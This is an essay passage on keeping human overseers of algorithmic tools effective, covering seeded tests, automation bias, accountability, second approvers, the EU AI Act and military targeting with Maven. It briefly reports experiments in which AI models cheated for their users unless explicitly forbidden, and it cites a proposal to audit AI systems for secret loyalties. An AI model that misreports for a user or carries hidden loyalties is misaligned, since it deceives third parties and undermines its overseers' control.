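Airports have long used seeded cases because guns and bombs rarely turn up in luggage, and people often miss things they rarely see. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out at once whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

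Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports how 51 screeners there rated a sample of 600 images. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay in plain view on top of a small purse. Of the images of loose items in trays, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of the images of bags.

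Projected threats that look fake are easier to catch, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons these screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better in certification tests. The scores should also reveal a decline over time, as long as the images stay equally realistic.

Tests run by outsiders can produce much worse results. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams got weapons or explosives past American screeners 95% of the time. Those tests covered more than reading X-rays, so the figure isn't comparable with the 88%. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate, provides a closer comparison. At 40 airports, screeners did worse in undercover tests run by a contractor than in those run by local employees of the Transportation Security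 Administration. Officials acknowledged that the local tests hadn't always stayed secret.

Planting cases also changes how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters, and sometimes added extra trials that always contained one of the two. In one experiment, adding these trials raised the detection rate on the ordinary trials from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that the extra trials usually contained. For the other letter, the rate rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planting false face matches could therefore keep sergeants alert to those errors but do little to help them catch wrong addresses. A department that plants cases also can't be sure how careful its staff would be without them.

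### A software fault in a child welfare office

Allegheny County accidentally ran a version of a seeded test. Its software scored each child-welfare report from 1 to 20 and flagged those with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged report uninvestigated. After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

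In an earlier paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of those the software had shown by mistake. Staff also investigated many reports whose displayed scores were too low. Families in those reports were more likely to receive services after an investigation than other families with similar displayed scores, which suggests that staff had been right to look further.

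This is encouraging evidence that trained people can resist a faulty score in real work, but the evidence is weaker for reports that were wrongly flagged. The later analysis by Fogliato and colleagues included only 41 of these, so the gap between 34% and 43% could easily be chance. Staff also seemed to investigate wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, which hints at automation bias. The fault didn't affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed in ways that staff could see.

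Staff could still look up the correct records, and many had learned the job before the scores existed. People hired later might do worse. The researchers also pooled the data from the 17 months after the launch, so the study doesn't show whether staff grew less willing to override the score as they got used to it. Regular seeded cases would have shown this.

### What a randomised rollout adds

Sergeants who volunteer for new software may already differ from those who don't, and so may stations whose chiefs ask for it. If a department instead draws lots to decide which stations get the software in January and which wait a year, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

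Suppose approvals at a stated 0.85 rise from 10% to 40% in the stations with the software, and from 10% to 25% in those still waiting for it. The software then accounts for about 15 points of the 30-point rise in the stations that have it, and something else, perhaps a new chief's demand for arrests, accounts for the rest. One unusual sergeant could distort the result if there are only a few stations, so the department needs to include as many as it can.

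Randomising also helps with what Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call selective labels. A court never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have behaved well if released, so it can't count its mistakes. But it can compare the number of mistakes made with and without AI advice. Suppose a court randomly splits 200 defendants into two equal groups, and the same number in each group, H, would behave well if released. With AI advice, judges release 70, of whom 60 behave and 10 reoffend. They have wrongly detained H − 60 and wrongly released 10, for a total of H − 50 mistakes. Without advice, they release 75, of whom 62 behave and 13 reoffend, for a total of H − 49. H is unknown, but it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other, leaving a difference of one mistake, which the advice prevented.

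The Dane County bail trial, which Ben-Michael and colleagues used, randomised cases, so it couldn't detect a lasting change in the judge. An organisation looking for value drift has to randomise people or whole offices.

### Tests that staff can spot

*Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that forensic analysts behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. Keeping tests secret takes work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's crime laboratory slipped fake evidence into its caseload. Analysts completed 901 test cases by the end of 2018 and spotted 51 of them, some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer's and one because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. The lab gave analysts a Starbucks card for each correct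 guess and charged them a dollar for each wrong one, so that they would report their suspicions and the lab could make better fakes.

By 2018 the lab aimed to make test cases 5% of its work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time employees. Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is good news about the lab. But a test that everybody passes may not reveal a small decline, so a department should also plant some errors that its staff currently miss about half the time.

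### Watching the staff

Houston mostly tested whether analysts did their work correctly, whereas sessions at stated probabilities measure how much a person values an innocent suspect's freedom. Many employees would reasonably object to a manager keeping that on file. If a low score can keep them from being promoted, they will also give the answer they think the manager wants. An outside group could hold the individual results and give the department only averages, but it would still need to know who each person was to distinguish people who changed from people who left.

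Some judgments have no right answer to score them against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software whose maker has set a minimum selection rate for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept the maker's idea of fairness, so it is also unclear which decisions count as errors. Similarly, the tests can show that sergeants' threshold for acting has dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, but the department and the public have to decide whether that is worse.

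Moral restraint is even harder to test. A department can plant a faulty warrant request, but it can't order sergeants to beat a suspect to see who refuses. It can ask them on paper what they would do, but nearly all of them will know the expected answer.

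## What kinds of oversight could counter these changes?

If tests show that a police department's sergeants have begun approving weaker warrants, the right remedy depends on the cause. Sergeants who have forgotten how to compare faces need practice, and requiring a second signature won't restore the skill. Those who still can but have stopped bothering need a reason to do it. The table matches the main remedies to the problems they address.

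| Problem | Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Record one's own judgment before seeing the tool's | Tested on laypeople and radiologists | People also reject more good advice |
| Deference | Make people account for their accuracy | Tested, with success among students but not pilots | Reviewers' time |
| Lost skill | Regular work without the tool | Proposed, with indirect evidence from pilots | More mistakes during practice |
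| Lost restraint | Explicit instructions instead of vague goals | Tested for minutes, at low stakes | Delegating takes more work |
| Lost restraint | A named person who is responsible | Proposed | A junior person may take the blame for a bad system |
| Lost restraint | Tools that refuse | Tested on AI models, not for lasting effects on users | Buyers can switch to tools that obey |
| Power in one person's hands | A second approver | Tested, with disappointing results | Twice the staff time |
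| Power in one person's hands | Rotation between posts | Tested in a bribery game | Lost experience |
| Power in one person's hands | Outside review | Tested on Indonesian road projects | Misconduct may move to where nobody looks |

These remedies address possible causes of value drift or limit the harm that operators can do if their values change. No published trial seems to have tested whether any of them prevents the drift.

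### Judging before the tool does

An operator who sees the software's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to prevent this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system gave advice, which was sometimes wrong. One design made people choose before they saw the advice, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and another showed it only if they asked.

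People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing, than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. But they rated the most effective designs worst. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs, and Shaw and Nave found that such people already resist wrong answers better than others. In an organisation, the staff most likely to accept wrong answers may therefore benefit least.

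Professionals who make their own judgment before seeing an AI tool's answer seem to trust the tool less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. The extra step didn't make them slower.

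Whether this trade is worth making depends on the harm at stake. Suppose a rule that sergeants judge first leads them to reject 3 more wrong face matches out of every 100, but also 9 more correct ones. If a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as a rightful one is good, the rule prevents 27 units of harm and gives up 9 units of benefit. If a wrongful arrest is only twice as bad, the rule prevents 6 units and gives up 9, so the department would do better without it.

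Recorded first judgments also show what the operator thinks, even if every final decision matches the software's. A file of them might show that a sergeant now approves blurry stills that would once have gone back for more evidence. But the record is useful only if sergeants take the first judgment seriously, and they may not if they know the software's answer is coming.

The rule can also leave a tool with almost no effect. In Douglas County, where caseworkers already judged first, the risk score changed only two of the decisions that Eiermann and colleagues studied. An agency that gets this result should ask whether it needs the score.

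### Accounting for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier research. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues had found no such effect, perhaps because professional pilots already feel accountable whatever an experimenter tells them.

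It also matters whom people answer to. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will answer to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has views they can't guess. People who know what their audience wants tend to supply it. A sergeant who answers to a chief with a public target for arrests has a reason to sign more warrants, however carefully the chief asks for explanations.

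A department could have someone outside the sergeant's chain of command pick ten decisions a month at random and ask the sergeant to explain them before anyone knows how the cases turned out. The sample should include warrants on which the sergeant followed the software. If only sergeants who overrule the software have to explain themselves, the department will add to the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, and sergeants will defer to the software more.

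Shaw and Nave's payments and feedback also led people to reject more wrong answers, but a police department usually can't tell a sergeant within minutes whether a suspect was guilty. Reviewers can judge the sergeant's reasoning well before anyone knows whether the conclusion was right.

### Practice without the tool

Aviation regulators have already tried to counter the loss of skill that automation can cause. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble.

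*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) suggests which skills need practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

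If working on warrants is similar to flying, matching photographs for half an hour a month wouldn't exercise the abilities sergeants are most likely to lose. They would need to work through whole cases without the software, including the case in which an exhausted teenager has confessed to everything. This is a guess from one small study of a different job, and Casner and colleagues didn't test whether practice restored the pilots' abilities.

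The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that regular work without AI would solve the problem, because the doctors who found fewer growths were still performing many colonoscopies without it. Either that work wasn't enough to prevent a loss of skill, or something else caused the drop and more unaided work might not have been the right remedy.

Practicing on real cases without the tool also harms people when it leads to extra mistakes. Suppose sergeants make mistakes on 2% of warrants with the tool and 4% without it. Working without it one day in ten raises the overall rate to 2.2%, or two extra mistakes in every 1,000 warrants. A department could avoid most of these extra mistakes by having sergeants decide alone and then running the tool before anyone acts on the warrant. Deciding first would still give them practice, although it's less demanding than working a day without the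 tool.

### Keeping restraint when an agent does the work

In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, far more people stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules than when they could turn a dial toward profit. An organisation can use this by making staff spell out what an AI agent may do. But people buy agents so that they can state a goal and leave the details to the software. As a compromise, the sergeant could still ask for a finished warrant application, but the agent would list every piece of evidence it left out and the sergeant would initial each omission. The sergeant would find it hard to initial "Witness hesitated over photographs" without noticing what it said. Engelmann and colleagues' experiment suggests that plain wording would matter more than a detailed preview.

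Naming the responsible person is meant to stop an operator from blaming the machine for harm. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports that a Senate committee adopted a measure from Mark Kelly of Arizona intended to keep humans ultimately responsible for the use of force. Salatino and colleagues found that military cadets felt less responsible when an AI system advised them. But in their pilot study the cadets attacked about as often either way, so restoring the feeling of responsibility might not change what people do.

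A sense of responsibility can't correct a false belief. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009, when Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon. By his account, the platoon's snipers, its machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all supported his false belief about where the enemy was. He authorized fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He thinks software that could flag contradictions between sources might have changed the outcome, but he wants people to keep making the decision to kill.

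Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. A sergeant who has to sign 40 warrants a day might be legally responsible for all of them but have time to read only five. A fair rule would also have to hold whoever set the quota responsible.

Tools can also limit what their users do with them. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, an explicit ban on misreporting made AI models less likely to cheat for their users. Such limits protect third parties whether or not the user's values have changed. But a customer who is refused can look for another supplier. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic would not let its models run weapons that select and attack targets with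 no human involvement. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use".

### When enforced good conduct helps the selfish

In an economic model from November 2026, letting anyone choose an AI agent that can't behave badly can make decent people rarer. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu, uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or exploit the other.

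Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person earns nothing and the other earns 5. Selfish people care only about these earnings. Conditional cooperators also enjoy mutual cooperation, which adds the equivalent of 3, so they prefer cooperating with a cooperator (3 + 3 = 6) to exploiting one (5). Nobody can see which type a stranger is. A conditional cooperator should therefore cooperate only if the chance that the stranger will do so is at least

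κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = (1 − 0) / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 0.5

R is the payment for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting someone and S for being exploited. The extra enjoyment is b. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, cooperation never starts, and everyone earns 1.

Suppose people now act through AI agents that others can identify. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. In the model, with these numbers, 70% of the conditional cooperators choose the moral agent. The rest choose the unconstrained agent and cooperate only when they meet a moral one. Selfish people also choose the unconstrained agent, but they exploit every moral agent they meet. Conditional cooperators now earn about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1.

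Everybody is better off than before, but selfish people gain most. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* assumes that preferences spread when the people who hold them earn more, so conditional cooperators become rarer. With these numbers, their share falls to one sixth of the population. At that point a moral agent meets too few cooperators to be worth using, and demand for it disappears. Safeguards that occasionally fail can make the decline worse, because they keep the moral agent attractive for longer.

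The outcome can change if people may refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is unconstrained. In one equilibrium, a stable pattern in which nobody gains by switching, both types use moral agents and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, so selfish preferences have no advantage. But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the model has other equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

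If the model is right, a safeguard that individuals adopt voluntarily needs support from the people they deal with. A court could provide it by refusing warrant applications from any AI agent that can leave out a witness's doubts. Scrupulous sergeants would then no longer lose arrests to colleagues whose software omits those doubts on request. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon did the opposite by turning away the supplier that had the constraint.

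### Checks on one person's power

Requiring two signatures can check an operator who has gained too much power, but it helps little unless the two officers judge separately and each stays as careful as they would be alone. If each catches 80% of bad warrants and they judge separately, only 4% get past both (0.20 × 0.20). If the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, 20% get through. If each relaxes because the other is there, so that both catch only 60%, 16% get through (0.40 × 0.40), which is little better than one careful officer and takes twice the staff time.

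Experiments suggest that the more pessimistic figures are realistic. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews missed unannounced problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. A second person may not restrain dishonesty either. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schikora had people decide alone or in pairs whether to accept corrupt deals, and the pairs were more corrupt. In their recorded messages, arguments for making money tended to prevail over concern for others.

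A second approver should decide without seeing the first one's answer and should gain nothing from saying yes. Using an obedient AI agent removes a colleague who might object to a request or report it, and a second approver restores that check. In Schikora's pairs, neither person risked being opposed or reported by the other, because both stood to profit.

Moving people between posts makes it harder for them to build up private arrangements. Klaus Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004) tested this with a laboratory game between officials and firms that could bribe them. When officials met a different firm in each round, bribes were smaller and bribery led to fewer bad decisions. The benefit came from breaking up relationships, so it may not carry over to a sergeant who acts alone in abusing a camera search. Rotation would still give that sergeant's successor a chance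 to notice odd searches in the records. It can also help detect value drift, because moving an operator to a post without the tool gives the department a chance to see which changes in values or judgment remain. However, rotation repeatedly replaces experienced people with beginners, who may rely on the software more.

The best field evidence on outside review comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken's study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road. Telling villages that the chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. Inviting villagers to monitor the project had little effect on average. Officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to relatives, which suggests that the audits changed how officials took advantage of the project more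 than their desire to do so.

An auditor can dig up a road and measure how much stone it contains, but it is harder to establish afterwards whether a sergeant had a good reason to search camera footage. A log of searches and the stated reasons would help. *AI-enabled coups* proposes similar but untested checks on power at a national scale, including auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving more than one group access to the most capable systems.

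### Green's objection to human oversight

Most governments have settled on a simpler safeguard, requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks this requirement can do more harm than good. Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The weakest rules only restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Europe's data protection law does. The strictest require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does when agencies use face recognition in important decisions.

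According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. If so, the policies are harmful, because they make it acceptable to adopt a tool that would otherwise get more scrutiny. Suppose a face recognition program is wrong in 10% of its matches. A city council might reject it if matches led straight to arrests, but accept it because a sergeant reviews each one. If the sergeant approves nearly everything, the result is almost the same as the system the council would have rejected. The vendor and the department can also blame the sergeant when an innocent person goes to jail.

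Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to publish its case and win approval through public review before using the tool. Some tools would be rejected however good the oversight was, because they violate basic rights or don't suit the decision, but Green doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms entirely or let them decide alone.

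One reply to Green is that overseers sometimes catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had access to records that weren't used in the score, overrode many of the scores that a software fault had distorted. Green's approach can accommodate this, since the county could submit the evidence. A harder problem is that officials have rarely had to show that their existing way of deciding works either. Suppose officials working alone make 10 mistakes in 100 cases, and officials with an algorithm make 6, though they catch hardly any of the algorithm's errors. Under a rule requiring effective oversight, the algorithm would be rejected and officials would go on making the four extra mistakes. Skitka's students were in roughly this position, because they did better overall with an aid even though they usually missed its failures.

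Whether that reply succeeds depends on more than the total number of mistakes. The remaining six might fall on a group that the officials had treated fairly, or be harder to appeal. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but argues that institutions should plan for this, as democracies do when they limit terms of office and require officials to justify decisions. On this view, institutions should respond to a poor overseer by adding checks around the person rather than giving up on the role.

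Requiring proof before adoption could also miss slow value drift. An agency can test its overseers for a few weeks before it buys a tool, but the worry is how their values might change over five years. Approval would have to expire, and renewal would require fresh evidence.

Green's standard would be hard for Maven to meet. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The rise in deaths doesn't show that AI caused them, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time. But Green puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool. The military also couldn't publish much of its evidence, so a legislature or an independent inspector with security clearance would have to review it on the public's behalf.

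### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many police, hiring and welfare tools count as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

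The EU originally planned for these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as policing and hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. A package of amendments called the "digital omnibus" moves those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

Teaching people about automation bias only partly prevents it. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught crews about the bias, the crews followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced problems as before. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks address the main weakness of second approvers. But countries can drop the requirement for police, border and asylum work if they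 consider it disproportionate, so a European sergeant might still approve a match alone.

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, the main military rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training for operators and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways.

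Sources disagree about the directive's current status. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says it was last updated in 2023. But Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that a Defense Department memo on AI, issued that January, had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. In June, the advocacy group ARI still quoted the requirement as department policy in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A memo can set priorities that undercut a directive without formally amending it, which would explain the disagreement.

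Neither the AI Act nor the directive requires anyone to check whether operators change over time. The Act requires developers to monitor how their systems perform after sale, and the directive requires the armed forces to train operators and review the training. A department could satisfy Article 14 with a sergeant who was alert in January but approves everything by December. To catch that decline, a rule would have to require testing operators at the start and repeatedly afterward, for example with seeded cases.

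The directive also leaves out much of the software that officers now use. It covers weapons, while Maven suggests targets and leaves the attack to a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a House proposal would bring such decision-support systems under similar controls. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that the Pentagon had used many of these systems to plan strikes in Iran.

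### What changed after Minab

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, changed its procedures after the strike on the school in Minab. The military's databases had still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether civilians or the military use a building. The command has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

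A software check that flags old records addresses one real cause of the disaster, an old record that nobody had questioned. But it may also teach analysts to rely on the software instead of questioning records themselves. Suppose 10 planned targets are based on dangerously old records, and analysts working alone would catch 5. If the check flags 8 and the analysts examine the other 2 as carefully as before, they will catch 1 and miss 1. If they treat unflagged targets as cleared, they will miss 2, which is still better than missing 5. But if the check relies on the same faulty records and flags only 3, analysts who trust it will miss 7.

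The benefit therefore depends on whether the check uses evidence independent of the original record, which the added public information should help provide. The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven can't correct the military's official databases. Somebody still has to fix a wrong entry after the software flags it. Otherwise the entry could mislead the next analyst or another program.

With the new check in place, deaths from outdated records might fall even as analysts lose the habit of asking what a building is. The command could test for this loss by having analysts review some old targets with the check switched off and comparing the results with those from before it was introduced.

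The Pentagon had earlier removed a human check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a program launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were and analyzing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Many of them had reason to defend the program, but its staff would have asked the question that now has to come from the software. The changes listed by The Yeshiva World don't include restoring the program.

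They also don't include a limit on how many targets an officer may review in a day. American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly worked as programmed, and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. A limit would allow more time for every human check. Commanders would object that targets move and that delay can get their own soldiers killed. That objection is stronger for a missile launcher than for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

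### What Congress has heard

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes, including Joseph Chapa, who had interviewed American drone crews. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Green makes a similar argument about courts and welfare offices.

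Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another of the witnesses, later told O'Connor that targeting systems mainly serve to produce as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning. If he's right, better review of each target would not correct this larger mistake, because the officers who approve individual strikes don't decide whether carrying out so many strikes serves any purpose. Oversight would have to cover the commanders who set the pace.

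The warning about approval also applies to bills before Congress. Kelly's amendment would make a human ultimately responsible but might not give that person the time or information to decide well. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand goes further. Responsible Statecraft reports that it would require senior defense officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, nuclear command and cyber operations, and to notify Congress. That would put responsibility on people with the power to refuse a system, as Green wants, as well as on the officer at the screen. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the attention from Congress but find that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

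A senior official who approves a system before it enters service knows only how its operators behave when it's new. Congress could make the approval expire after a year. To renew it, the armed forces would have to report how often operators had caught planted errors and how they had judged cases without the software. None of the bills seems to include this, and it would cost money and take up operators' time during a war, when commanders can least spare either.
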